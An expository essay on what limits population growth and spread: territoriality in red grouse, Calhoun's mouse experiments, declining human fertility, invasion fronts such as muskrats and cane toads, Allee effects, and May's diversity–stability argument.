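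Even when predators or disease hold a population far below what its food would support, it usually keeps its range. Rabbits still live across most of Australia, and hares still live throughout the northern forest after centuries of crashes. A predator or disease that depends on one species declines along with that species, as the predators do in the Lotka–Volterra model, and survivors in remote places can then multiply. In a large range, some places are likely to escape the worst of any outbreak, and resistance has more chances to arise. Predator–prey models of space probes therefore have to explain why whole regions would have no probes, not just why there would be fewer.

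Predators and diseases that attack several species are more dangerous, because they can survive on common species while they destroy a rare one. Kissui and Packer (2004), in *Top down population regulation of a top predator*, a study of lions in Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, note that when a germ infects many species, its incidence in any one of them may have little to do with how common that species is. The brown tree snake, which people accidentally brought to Guam, eliminated most of the island's native forest birds and could live on lizards as the birds disappeared. Those birds had only a small island to live on, but the American chestnut once grew across much of the eastern United States. In the first half of the twentieth century, an introduced fungus that can also live on oaks killed nearly every mature chestnut in the native forest. Old roots still send up shoots across much of the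 tree's former range, but the fungus usually kills them before they can produce seed.

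## Do populations stop growing by changing their behaviour?

Animals can limit one another's numbers even when food is plentiful and there are no predators. Some drive rivals off breeding grounds, and some breed less when crowded. People can also limit their numbers by marrying late or choosing to have small families. Such behaviour matters for the strong claim, that growth ends well before a system fills all it could reach, because it can take effect long before resources run out.

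### Territories

A territory is an area that an animal defends against others of its species. If animals can't breed without one, the number of breeders depends on how many territories fit into the habitat. A moor of 100 hectares has room for 50 males with two hectares each. If the males become more aggressive and each takes four hectares, only 25 fit, even though the moor produces as much food as before. The other males leave, die or wait for an owner to die.

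Red grouse, moorland birds whose gut worms contribute to their population crashes, also seem to limit their numbers through territorial behaviour. Males claim territories in autumn and defend them until spring. The birds eat only a very small share of the available heather, and better heather did not prevent a decline. According to *Insights into population ecology from long-term studies of red grouse*, experiments in which researchers removed birds from two Scottish moors indicated that grouse need a territory to breed, though Hudson and colleagues later disputed this using data from sparse populations.

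In *Territorial behaviour and population dynamics in red grouse Lagopus lagopus scoticus* (2003), Mougeot, Redpath and colleagues tested whether aggression limits grouse numbers. They chose two areas of one square kilometre on each of two moors in northern England. On one area they gave adult males testosterone implants, which made them more aggressive for three months in autumn. On the other they gave males implants without the hormone. The testosterone-treated males kept young males from settling. *The effect of aggressiveness on the population dynamics of a territorial bird* (2003) reports that this halved the breeding density and turned growing populations into declining ones.

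The effect continued into the second autumn, even though Mougeot's team gave no testosterone that year. Few young males settled on the treated areas, and numbers there kept falling faster than on the untreated areas. The team concluded that past contests influence how aggressive males are the following year. Such a delay could produce cycles, as other delays do. One explanation for the delay is that males tolerate their relatives. While numbers are rising, sons settle near their fathers and clusters of relatives build up. Once space runs short, tolerance breaks down, fewer young males settle and neighbours are less often related, which keeps aggression high after the peak.

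Nobody has yet tested this explanation by manipulating family groups in the field. Critics also doubted that territorial behaviour could cause cycles, and *Socially induced red grouse population cycles* (2005) attributes this partly to an old assumption that territories must stabilise a population. The implants show that extra aggression can reduce numbers, but not that aggression naturally changes enough to do so. In a separate experiment, males given testosterone had almost twice as many worms as untreated males a year later, so parasites may also have contributed to the lasting effect.

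In another experiment, which did not use hormones, Robert Moss and colleagues removed a few territorial males each year from a Scottish population that they expected to peak and then crash. The population stayed at about the same density for five years, until the removals stopped, while a population left alone went through the expected cycle. The number of worms did not follow the number of grouse, so behaviour is the more likely cause in this case. There is therefore good evidence that territoriality limits density. But a sparse population can still occupy the whole moor, and young males that fail to find a territory have a reason to look for one elsewhere.

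### Calhoun's mice

In 1968, John Calhoun of the US National Institute of Mental Health began the most famous experiment on crowding. He put four pairs of mice into a square enclosure 2.57 metres wide, with ample food and water and no predators. His 1973 paper *Death Squared* reports that after the first litters, the population doubled about every 55 days and reached 620 by day 315. The doubling time then rose to about 145 days, and numbers peaked at 2,200 on day 560. The nest boxes had room for 3,840 mice, and Calhoun calculated that the feeders could serve about 9,500.

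No mouse born after day 600 survived. Females abandoned or attacked their young, and later stopped conceiving. Many males neither fought nor courted, and spent their time eating, sleeping and grooming. By June 1972 only 122 mice were left, and all of them were too old to breed. Small groups that Calhoun's team moved to uncrowded enclosures did not recover normal social behaviour.

Calhoun thought his results were a warning for humanity, and popular accounts still present them as proof that crowding or abundance destroys societies. But he reported on a single population with no uncrowded enclosure for comparison, so it is hard to separate the effects of crowding from those of disease, inbreeding or some fault in the enclosure. The mice also could not leave, as mice that lose fights in the wild can. Their density peaked at about 330 mice per square metre of floor, while a severe mouse plague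 on Australian farmland reaches about one mouse per ten square metres.

In the 1950s the British biologists Peter Crowcroft and F. P. Rowe kept wild house mice in pens with more food than they could eat. These populations also levelled off, largely because most females stopped breeding, but they did not die out. When the researchers gave mice from a crowded pen more space, the females began to breed again. Crowding can therefore stop growth in mice before food runs out, but this limit disappeared once the mice could spread.

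### Restraint for the good of the group

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, who helped to start the grouse research, proposed that animals restrain their breeding to protect their food supply. On this view, territories and social rank determine which animals breed, and gatherings such as the evening flights of starlings let animals judge how numerous they are. Groups that bred without restraint would ruin their food supply and die out, and members of restrained groups would move into the empty ground. If he was right, evolution would regularly produce populations that stop growing before they reach the limit of their food supply.

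The objection is that selection within each group favours animals that breed more. Suppose 99% of pairs in a population leave two surviving young, but 1% inherit a tendency to breed more and leave three. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained animals then grows by a factor of 1.5 each generation, so the unrestrained type makes up more than half of the population after 12 generations and about 97% after 20. If the food then runs out, both types suffer, so the shortage doesn't favour restraint. Selection between groups could outweigh this only if unrestrained groups died out quickly and restrained groups kept unrestrained migrants out. John Maynard Smith, George Williams and David Lack made versions of this argument in the 1960s, and most biologists accepted it.

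Lack also argued that animals that seem to limit their breeding are often raising as many young as they can. When Christopher Perrins added chicks to swifts' nests near Oxford to make broods of four, fewer young survived per nest than in broods of three, because the parents could not feed them all. Territorial behaviour has a similar explanation. A male grouse that drives others away gets more food or a better chance of a mate, and this limits the population only as a side effect.

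Selection between groups is still possible in special conditions. The geneticist Richard Lewontin suggested in 1970 that the milder strains of myxoma virus in Australia's rabbits were an example. The viruses inside one rabbit form a group, and groups that quickly kill their rabbit spread less. Few animal populations are divided into groups so separate and short-lived. Wherever some individuals could gain by breeding more, selection tends to remove restraint, so restraint among animals is weak support for the strong claim.

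### Why human births fell

Human populations have long limited births in a way that resembles territoriality. In much of north-western Europe before industrialisation, couples usually married only when they could support a household. Women married at about 25 on average, and a tenth or more never married. In England, people tended to marry later when wages fell, so births fell too. This was the foresight Malthus had in mind.

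The demographic transition begins when better food, sanitation and medicine reduce deaths, and it ends when births have fallen too. Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year per 1,000 people. Its population grows by 0.2% a year and takes about 350 years to double. If deaths fall to 15 while births stay at 40, growth rises to 2.5% and the doubling time drops to 28 years. Once births also fall to 15, growth stops. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. Famine did not cause this slowdown, during which life expectancy rose by decades.

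More food supported a larger population of Gause's *Paramecium*, but in the demographic transition families had fewer children as they became richer. Demographers explain this in several ways. Parents who expect all their children to survive need fewer births to reach the family size they want. Schooling makes children more expensive, and women who can find paid work give up more income by having them. Contraception makes it easier to stop having children. None of these explanations fits everywhere. Births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before the country industrialised. Fertility in Bangladesh fell from nearly seven children per woman in the early 1970s to just over two by the 2010s, while most people were still poor. Ideas about family size probably also spread from person to person.

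It isn't clear that crowding does much to lower human fertility. In a 2006 study of 145 countries, Wolfgang Lutz, Maria Rita Testa and Dustin Penn found that fertility tended to be lower where population density was higher, even after they allowed for income and other factors. Yet fertility is also low in Canada and Finland, which have plenty of empty land. If births don't respond to density, there is no reason for them to settle at the level that keeps a population constant.

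### The coming peak

That level is about 2.1 children per woman in countries where few children die. It is slightly above two because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world average at 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990. The UN expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80% chance that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In late October 2026, the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

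Most of the population growth still to come results from past growth. Where earlier generations had many children, many women are now reaching childbearing age, so births can exceed deaths for decades even if each woman has only two children. The UN attributes 79% of the increase expected by 2054 to this effect, called population momentum.

Several other forecasters expect an earlier and lower peak. *Health forecasting*, from IHME, a health research institute in Seattle, projects a peak of 9.73 billion people in 2064 and a fall to 8.79 billion by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They put the world's replacement level nearer 2.2 births per woman, because more children die in poor countries, and think fertility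 has probably already fallen below it. Their evidence includes recent figures from 37 countries that together recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

Forecasts diverge further after the population peaks. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by Samir KC, a demographer at the institute. In his central scenario, women eventually average 1.75 children, and the population falls from about 10 billion in 2100 to 4.2 billion in 2300. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. Small differences in family size matter because decline compounds just as growth does. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and the population halves roughly every two generations.

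None of these paths levels off as a logistic curve would. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1, and the data so far support this. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked at how many children women had over their lives, because annual birth rates can rise or fall when women change only the timing of births. Where lifetime averages had fallen low, they had not rebounded. Policies that encourage births can raise the annual figures without much changing the lifetime average.

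Humans may thus stop multiplying before food shortages force them to. Experts quoted in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, think the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under optimal conditions, though not under present ones. Humans are the best single example of growth ending early through behaviour, but they are only one species, and their low fertility has lasted for only a few generations.

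### Could high fertility return through selection?

The argument against Wynne-Edwards also applies to people. If some have many children who inherit the tendency or learn it at home, each generation will contain more people who want large families. A population that averages 1.5 children can include a small group that averages six, and that group's share will grow. Some writers extend this reasoning to civilisations that choose not to expand.

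Jason Collins and Lionel Page's *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019) added the inheritance of fertility to a population forecast. The UN's method had assumed that fertility in countries past the demographic transition would settle around a long-term average. In Collins and Page's model, it rises because children from large families make up a growing share of the population and partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more children. They therefore predicted a larger world population than the UN did.

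Parents and children resemble each other only weakly in family size. In modern Western populations the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Genes may account for some of the resemblance. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) studied church records from Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, and found that women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. They attributed much of the change to natural selection, since women who started earlier had larger families.

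The Amish, a Christian group in North America who avoid much modern technology, grew from about 180,000 people in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024, almost entirely through births. At that rate, their population doubles roughly every 20 years and would exceed the present population of the United States in about two centuries.

One reply is that many children leave such groups, but whether this stops the growth depends on how many leave. Suppose that 1% of a population belongs to a group whose women average six children, while all other women average 1.5. Suppose also that anyone who leaves the group adopts the smaller family size, and that an average of 2.1 children per woman keeps numbers constant. The table shows the size of the whole population over time, starting from 100, for three different percentages of children staying in the group.

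| Generation | 85% stay | 50% stay | 30% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 58 | 56 | 54 |
| 4 | 69 | 38 | 30 |
| 6 | 270 | 38 | 17 |
| 8 | 1,519 | 59 | 10 |
| 10 | 8,925 | 110 | 6 |

The group grows if more than 35% of its children stay, or 2.1 of the six. If 85% stay, the group makes up half of the population after four generations. If half stay, the group still reverses the population's decline, but the population takes about ten generations to regain its original size. About 85% or more of Amish children now join the church as adults, so departures alone would not stop the Amish from growing.

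Fertility can also fall inside a group that keeps its members, which is a more serious problem for the selection argument. Hutterite women, who belong to another communal Christian group in North America, averaged around ten children in the mid-twentieth century, but only about half as many by the 1990s. Among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, the average fell from about 7.5 in the early 2000s to about 6.4 two decades later. In Quebec as a whole, where Catholic families had long been large, fertility fell from nearly four children per woman in 1960 to about two by 1970, despite whatever effect selection had had on Île aux Coudres.

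Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist (2014) modelled both processes in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. If people choose among a fixed set of ways of life and children tend to copy their parents, fertility eventually rises. But if new ways of life with small families keep appearing and spreading quickly, low fertility can last, because selection must start again each time. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, in the closing remarks of their paper, which Sawyer (2026) reproduces in *New Paper*, predict that very low fertility will continue but accept that a change in the make-up of the population could alter this.

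Low fertility could therefore last for centuries, but only if each new high-fertility group also changes its habits or loses most of its children. One lasting exception would restart growth, which would continue until scarce resources, enemies or another change in behaviour stopped it.

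## What stops a species from spreading over new ground?

Animals that find no room in a crowded place, such as young grouse without a territory, can look for it elsewhere. How quickly a species spreads this way depends on how fast it multiplies and how far its members travel.

### The speed of a front

In 1937 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher calculated how fast an advantageous gene would spread along a shoreline. Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, applied similar mathematics to whole populations. Suppose that animals wander at random, with no preferred direction. Let D measure how fast they disperse, so that after a time t the average squared distance from the starting point is 4Dt. The share of animals farther away than a distance R is then e^(−R²/4Dt). If one ancestor has e^(rt) descendants by that time, where r is the growth rate, the number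 expected beyond R is

e^(rt) × e^(−R²/4Dt)

Skellam placed the edge of the population at the distance beyond which only one animal should remain. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives R² = 4rDt², or

R = 2√(rD)·t

The edge therefore moves outward at a constant speed of 2√(rD).

This derivation assumes the population grows without limit everywhere, but adding crowding doesn't change the speed. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, recount how mathematicians proved that a population with logistic growth at every point spreads at the same speed, with r as its uncrowded growth rate. The carrying capacity, K, does not appear in the formula, so doubling it puts twice as many animals behind the front without making the front move faster. However crowded the interior is, animals at the edge live in almost empty country and multiply at almost the full rate.

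The total population stops growing exponentially even while the front is still moving at full speed. Once the interior is full, the population is roughly K per square kilometre multiplied by the occupied area, which grows with the square of time. The population therefore quadruples between years 10 and 20 but takes another 20 years to quadruple again.

The speed of a population's front is proportional to the square root of its growth rate, r, so enemies that slow the population's growth slow its front less. Halving r reduces the speed by only 29%. To cut the speed to a tenth, enemies would have to reduce r by 99%.

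### Muskrats in Europe

In 1905 five muskrats, North American rodents that Europeans farmed for their fur, escaped near Prague. Skellam used a map of their spread to plot the square root of the occupied area against time. The points lay close to a straight line, as expected if the front moves at a constant speed. The areas below are commonly quoted measurements from the map, and the other columns follow from treating each area as a circle.

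| Year | Area (km²) | Radius (km) | Average speed since 1905 (km per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 5,400 | 41 | 10.4 |
| 1911 | 14,000 | 67 | 11.1 |
| 1915 | 37,700 | 110 | 11.0 |
| 1920 | 79,300 | 159 | 10.6 |
| 1927 | 201,600 | 253 | 11.5 |

With a growth rate of 0.5 per year and a diffusion coefficient (D) of 60 square kilometres per year, the front would advance about 11 kilometres per year. Unchecked exponential growth at that rate would have multiplied the muskrats about 8,000-fold between 1909 and 1927, while the area they occupied grew 37-fold.

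Other processes could also produce a constant speed, so a straight line alone doesn't prove that the formula is right. A better test is to estimate r and D separately and predict the speed from them, as David Andow and colleagues did in 1990. For muskrats they predicted 6 to 32 kilometres per year, and the observed speeds in different regions ranged from about 1 to 25. For the cereal leaf beetle in North America they predicted under 2 kilometres per year, but it spread at more than 25. The formula assumes random walking, so it leaves out the rare long journeys that insects make on the wind or in a load of hay.

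After the last ice age, oaks spread about 600 miles back to northern Britain in what Skellam took to be at most 300 generations. He calculated that even if each oak left nine million mature daughters, a figure he deliberately set far too high, the typical distance between parent and daughter had to exceed half a mile. Acorns don't fall that far from the tree, so he concluded that animals such as rooks must have carried them, unless some oaks had survived the ice in sheltered valleys.

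Real fronts are also less regular than the model. Shanafelt (2023), in *A digital GIS update to the classic Ulbrich's 1930 map of muskrat*, found the same overall circular spread as earlier researchers, but it broke down in places at a finer scale. *The spread of non‐native species*, a review of biological invasions, describes fronts that advance in pulses and jumps and then slow down. Golden jackals in Hungary have spread faster than a front moving at constant speed. In the model, the yearly percentage increase in area falls with the square root of the area occupied. *From invaders to residents* reports a fall closer to the cube root for the jackals, although the fitted curve explains only about a third of the variation. The area they added each year began to shrink once they occupied more than 50,000 square kilometres, over half the country.

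### Cane toads and the evolution of faster fronts

An invasion front can also speed up because the organisms in it evolve. In 1935 sugar growers brought 101 cane toads from Hawaii to north-eastern Australia to eat beetles, and released thousands of their offspring. The toads are poisonous to most Australian predators. According to NESCent's *Rapid Evolution in Cane Toads*, the toads' front advanced about 10 kilometres a year at first and about 50 later.

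*Welcome, toad overlords* (2006) includes a graph of the acceleration from Phillips, Brown, Webb and Shine (2006). The researchers waited for the front to reach their study site and measured toads for ten months as it passed. They found that longer-legged toads arrived first, as the Irish Times reported in *Toxic toads spread faster in Australia*. In Queensland populations, relative leg length was greatest among new arrivals and declined over the following 60 years.

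*Living on the Edge*, a review of invasion fronts, attributes such changes partly to spatial sorting. The toads that travel farthest in each generation end up together at the edge, where they can breed only with one another. Their young inherit some of the tendency to travel, and those that move farthest form the next edge. This can happen even if far-travelling toads leave no more offspring than others. When Phillips and colleagues later raised young toads from different populations under the same conditions, the offspring of toads from the front still moved farther.

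Longer legs may be only a small part of the explanation. *Locomotor performance in an invasive species* (Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues, 2010) found that toads from the front had more endurance than toads from long-settled areas, but were no faster. They also moved more often and followed straighter paths. *The evolution of growth rates on an expanding range edge* (2009) reports that tadpoles and young toads from the front also grow about 30% faster, which should let them breed earlier.

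Skellam's formula gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. A fivefold increase in speed requires a 25-fold increase in r multiplied by D. If faster development raised r by 30%, the front would have sped up by only 14%, so most of the acceleration must have come from dispersal. The experiment with young toads shows that at least some of the change is inherited, and selection at the edge favours animals that leave when there is empty land ahead. Evolution may not account for all of the acceleration, because the toads also moved into different country.

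### Unsuitable land and gaps

A front stops where deaths exceed births even without crowding. Migrants may keep arriving beyond that line, but they die faster than they breed, and their departure reduces the population behind them. Skellam showed that a strip of good habitat surrounded by deadly land must be at least π√(D/r) wide, or the population loses more animals across its edges than it can replace. With the muskrat figures above, the minimum is about 34 kilometres. Animals that turn back at the edge can persist in a narrower strip.

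It is hard to predict which environments will stop a species from spreading. According to *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations*, the toads now thrive in severely arid parts of Australia and have recently invaded cold mountain regions in the south-east. Their front advances more slowly through poor habitat, and Du and colleagues cite observations of temporary retreats.

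Biologists can test a range limit by moving plants or animals past it. Anna Hargreaves and colleagues reviewed such experiments in 2014. Most species did worse beyond their range than inside it, as expected if climate or habitat had stopped them. A substantial minority did not, so some species stop short of places where they could live. The strong claim requires this kind of evidence, but many of these species may simply have been unable to reach those places.

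A spreading population stops at a gap too wide for the animals to cross. Muskrats reached Britain only because fur farmers imported them, and trappers had exterminated the escaped animals by 1939. Similar efforts failed on the continent, where new muskrats could keep arriving overland.

Australian researchers now want to stop the spread of cane toads, which entered Western Australia in 2009, by creating a gap in their water supply. South of Broome, where the desert meets the ocean, toads could cross the dry country by using the tanks and troughs that ranchers fill for cattle. BHP's *Getting the jump on cane toad invasion* (2025) describes a plan, which the mining company funds with Curtin University, to keep toads away from artificial water in a zone 150 kilometres long. In modelling, the plan had a better than 99% chance of stopping them. Without containment, according to Scientific Frontline's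 *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara* (2025), toads will reach the Pilbara region beyond this zone within 10 to 20 years and could occupy up to 75% of it within three decades. The plan could still fail if somebody leaves a trough open or a toad crosses the zone in a truck.

### When the first arrivals are too few

Even on suitable land, a small founding group may die out because its members struggle to find mates, defend themselves poorly or become inbred. Biologists call a fall in the growth rate at low numbers the Allee effect, after the American zoologist Warder Allee. If the effect is strong, there is a threshold below which the population shrinks. A simple equation for this is

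dN/dt = sN(1 − N/K)(N/K − a)

where s sets the pace of growth and a is the threshold as a fraction of K. If K is 1,000 and a is 0.1, a group of 80 dies out but a group of 120 grows to 1,000.

The threshold also slows the front, whose speed becomes

√(sD/2) × (1 − 2a)

With a threshold at 10% of K, the front moves a fifth slower than it would with a threshold near zero. With a threshold at 40% of K it moves four fifths slower, and at half of K it stops. Above that it retreats, even though the land ahead is as good as the land behind.

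In patchy country, a species can stop spreading when too few migrants reach the next patch to start a growing group. Suppose that each patch can hold 1,000 animals, that groups smaller than 50 shrink by 20% a year, and that five migrants a year reach the first empty patch. The group there levels off at 25, where it loses five animals a year and gains five. It never reaches 50, so the species spreads no further. A single shipment of 60 animals would start the spread again. This is the clearest way a species could stop short of places it can both reach and live in.

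The spongy moth, a European forest pest, shows the Allee effect in North America. Where moths are scarce, many females never attract a male. Derek Johnson and colleagues reported in 2006 that the moth's front advances in pulses about four years apart. They attributed the pauses to the time populations near the edge need to produce enough migrants to get new colonies past the threshold. The effect has slowed the moth's spread but not stopped it.

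Failed introductions are weaker evidence of an Allee effect than they seem. Du and colleagues cite a global set of 1,466 bird introductions, of which 744 (51%) failed to establish a population. Some of those birds were probably in an unsuitable climate, and some groups must have died out by bad luck. In a simple model where animals breed and die independently, with 0.6 births and 0.5 deaths per animal per year, a group of five has a 40% chance of eventually dying out even without an Allee effect. If deaths fall to 0.2, the chance drops to 0.4%. The five muskrats near Prague evidently had enough luck, or a high enough growth rate, to succeed.

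Behaviour might also remove the threshold. In Du and colleagues' mathematical model, animals at the edge advance or retreat to keep their density at a preferred level. If that level is high enough, though still below K, the population spreads from any starting size. This could explain how some invaders succeed from very small numbers, but the model does not show whether muskrats or toads behave this way.

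### Invaders that boom and then decline

Some invaders multiply to enormous numbers and then collapse. One possible cause is that they regain enemies. Mark Torchin and colleagues (2003) compared the parasites of 26 animal species at home and abroad. On average, a species had 16 kinds of parasite in its native range but seven where people had introduced it, only three of which came from home. Ecologists call this advantage enemy release, and it may fade as old parasites catch up or local ones adapt. *Does a biological invasion modify host immune responses to parasite infection?* explains that populations that leave their parasites behind may invest less in resource-intensive, specific immune defences, so an invader may also be less prepared when parasites return.

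A microscopic parasite can wipe out populations of tawny crazy ants, a South American species that forms dense colonies in the southern United States. Edward LeBrun and colleagues (2022) followed 15 infected populations in Texas. All of them declined, and about 60% disappeared. The team then introduced the parasite to two healthy populations, which also collapsed within a few years.

Nobody knows how common such collapses are. In 2004, Daniel Simberloff and Leah Gibbons searched for spontaneous crashes of introduced species and found few well-documented cases, most of which had no established cause. David Strayer and colleagues (2017) showed that a common way of measuring collapses, the fall from the highest count to a later low, greatly exaggerates both their frequency and their severity. If a population that fluctuates around 100 has counts of 80, 130, 95, 70 and 110, this method gives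 a 46% collapse, from 130 to 70, even though the population has no downward trend. Strayer's team called for large, representative long-term datasets and warned that a boom and bust does not by itself reveal its cause.

### Crowding behind the front

When a species declines in the interior of its range, the decline affects the spreading edge only if its cause gets there too. Cane toads carry a lungworm that came with them from the Americas and slows the growth of young toads. The worm lags one to three years behind the edge, because toads there are sparse and seldom infect one another. A parasite or predator that depends on a single species has trouble catching up with that species' edge for the same reason. Toads in Queensland can therefore suffer from parasites, hunger and crowding while those at the western edge have none of these problems.

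The exception is a species with a strong Allee effect, which needs a steady supply of migrants from the interior. Suppose its threshold is 200 animals per patch. With a carrying capacity (K) of 1,000, the threshold is 20% of K and the front advances. If disease or hunger cuts K to 400, the threshold is half of K and the front stops. It stops because too few migrants leave the interior, not because the interior is full. Species that can start again from a handful of founders keep spreading until they reach land they can't live on or a gap they can't cross.

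## Does diversity keep any one species from taking over?

A spreading population usually enters areas where other species already live. In a 1958 book, the British ecologist Charles Elton argued that places with more species should be harder to invade. Quanta Magazine's *The Ecosystem Dynamics That Can Make or Break an Invasion* describes his two reasons: when many species share the resources, little is left for a newcomer, and a complex food web is more likely to contain a predator or parasite that can control it. Elton had noticed that invasions were most common on farmland, where people had removed most of the native species, and that insect outbreaks were frequent in northern forests but not in tropical ones.

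The argument also applies to species that have lived in a place for a long time. No organism is good at everything. Trees that grow fast in full sun tend to die in shade, and bacteria often become resistant to a virus by losing a protein that helped them feed. Suppose every habitat contains many competitors, each better than the others at something, and enemies that multiply on whatever becomes common. Any species that spreads would soon meet some of both, and its growth would end well before it filled all it could reach, as the strong claim requires.

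### Why coexistence is a puzzle

The simplest theory of competition predicts that one species will take over. Suppose two species of plankton live on the same nutrient. Species A needs 10 units of it per litre for births to match deaths, and species B needs only 8. B keeps multiplying until the nutrient falls to 8 units, and at that level A has more deaths than births and dies out. A smaller difference gives the same result more slowly. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Gause saw it in his laboratory tubes, where *Paramecium aurelia* and *P. caudatum* each did well alone, but *P. aurelia* drove out its larger relative when he grew them together on the same bacteria.

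In 1960 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson pointed out that a flask of seawater contains many species of plankton that compete for the same few nutrients. If the best competitor always eliminated the others, only one species should have remained long ago. He called this the paradox of the plankton. Tropical forests and coral reefs pose the same problem.

A pair of equations shows one way for competitors to coexist. Give two species the same carrying capacity, K, and let a be the effect of one rival relative to the effect of one member of the same species. The first species then grows at the rate

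dN₁/dt = rN₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K)

and the second follows the same equation with N₁ and N₂ exchanged. Let K be 1,000. If a is 0.5, a few members of the first species that arrive among 1,000 of the second grow at half their uncrowded rate, and both species settle at about 667. If a is 1.2, the newcomers die out, and whichever species arrived first keeps the ground. The two species coexist only if each restrains itself more than it restrains its rival, because whichever is rare then has the advantage.

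Xue and Goldenfeld (2017), in *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model*, divide the proposed solutions to the paradox into two groups. In one, competition never finishes, because the weather changes first or because different species win in different places. In the other, predators or other interactions hold back whichever species is winning.

### Enemies that follow the winner

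In the early 1970s Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell independently suggested that specialised enemies keep tropical forests diverse. Fungi and insects that attack one kind of tree gather around the adults, so seeds that fall near a parent usually die. As a tree species becomes more common, its seeds can reach fewer places free of these enemies. Robert Bagchi and colleagues tested this in a forest in Belize and reported in 2014 that spraying plots with fungicide reduced the diversity of seedlings by about 16%. The fungi were therefore helping rarer species, although most of the seedling diversity remained without them.

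Microbiologists call a similar idea "kill the winner". Many viruses infect only one strain of bacteria. When a strain starts to crowd out the others, its virus finds more victims and multiplies until the strain declines. For a strain with B bacteria and V viruses per unit of volume, the equations are

dB/dt = bB − eBT − pBV

dV/dt = βpBV − dV

where b is the strain's growth rate, T the density of all bacteria together, e the strength of competition among them, p the rate of infection, β the number of new viruses per infection and d the rate at which viruses decay. The viruses hold steady only when B equals d/(βp). As with the prey in the Lotka–Volterra model, the strain's own growth rate does not appear in this result. In Xue and Goldenfeld's example with ten strains, the fastest grows 60% faster than the slowest but is no more numerous. It just supports about 62% more viruses.

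These equations are flawed because they let a strain fall to a fraction of one bacterium and then recover. Xue and Goldenfeld replaced them with a simulation in which whole individuals reproduce and die at random. Strains died out by chance, and their viruses then died out for lack of hosts. In a typical run, all the bacteria were gone after roughly a hundred doubling times.

Evolution prevented the collapse unless mutations were too rare. Bacteria could mutate into neighbouring strains, and viruses could mutate to infect the new strains, so mutants replaced the strains that had died out. At intermediate mutation rates, the dominant strain kept changing, because a mutant that few viruses could infect dominated until more viruses could infect it. At high rates, all ten strains stayed near their equilibrium.

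The simulation exaggerates both the collapse and the rescue. It started with only about 25 bacteria of each strain, whereas a litre of seawater holds about a billion bacteria, so chance extinctions came unusually fast. In the run where all ten strains coexisted steadily, a bacterium changed strain about as often as it divided. Xue and Goldenfeld note that their model leaves out cells that drift in from elsewhere and restart a lost strain. In Quanta Magazine's *Evolution Saves Species From ‘Kill the Winner’ Disasters*, Goldenfeld says that if the model applies broadly, "monocultures are the exception, not the rule". Xue cautions in the same article that the model assumes evolution happens about as fast as births and deaths, whereas in foxes and hares it is much slower.

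### May's objection

Elton thought that having many species also made a community more stable. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, showed that the mathematics could point the other way. He imagined a community at equilibrium in which each species, left to itself, would return to its usual number after a disturbance. He then linked the species at random. If S is the number of species, C the probability that one affects another and σ the typical strength of an effect, the community almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance when

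σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly does not when the left-hand side is greater than 1. (Allesina Lab explains the criterion in this notation.) Each species feels the effects of about SC others. Because these effects are random in sign they partly cancel, and their total grows only as the square root of their number, but in a large enough community it still overwhelms each species' tendency to return. With 100 species and a tenth of the possible links, σ can be at most about 0.32. With 1,000 species the limit falls to 0.1.

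An unstable community does not necessarily end with one species taking over. Marcus, Turner and Bunin (2024), in *Extinctions as a vestige of instability*, studied what happens to competing species when the strength of competition gradually changes. Coexistence nearly always breaks down because one species' population falls to zero before the community becomes unstable. Many other species can survive that loss. May's result is therefore a limit on how many species can live together, and a community at that limit may still be far from a takeover.

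Real communities are also not random. In May's own example, communities of 12 species linked at random were almost never stable, but 35% were stable when he split the species into three separate groups of four with the same total number of links. *Stable coexistence in indefinitely large systems of competing species* (2024) proves that any number of competitors can coexist if each competes with only a limited number of others. According to *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, links between predators and prey make a community more stable, while competition and mutual help make it less stable. Jacquet, Massol and their co-workers looked for May's pattern in data from real ecosystems and found no relationship between complexity and stability in either direction (*No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, 2016).

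Field experiments partly support Elton. In more than 200 grassland plots in Minnesota, David Tilman found that the total mass of plants varied less from year to year where there were more species. This is partly because the species' separate ups and downs average out. If 16 equally common species each vary independently by 20%, their total varies by only 5%. But individual species were not clearly steadier in diverse plots, so a steady total is little evidence that diversity restrains any one of them.

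### Growth slower than exponential

In 2024 Ian Hatton and colleagues proposed a way out of May's result in *Diversity begets stability*. They dropped the assumption that an uncrowded population grows exponentially. In their model it grows in proportion to a power of its biomass, with an exponent k below 1. If we count individuals instead of biomass and leave out deaths and competition, the equation is

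dN/dt = rN^k

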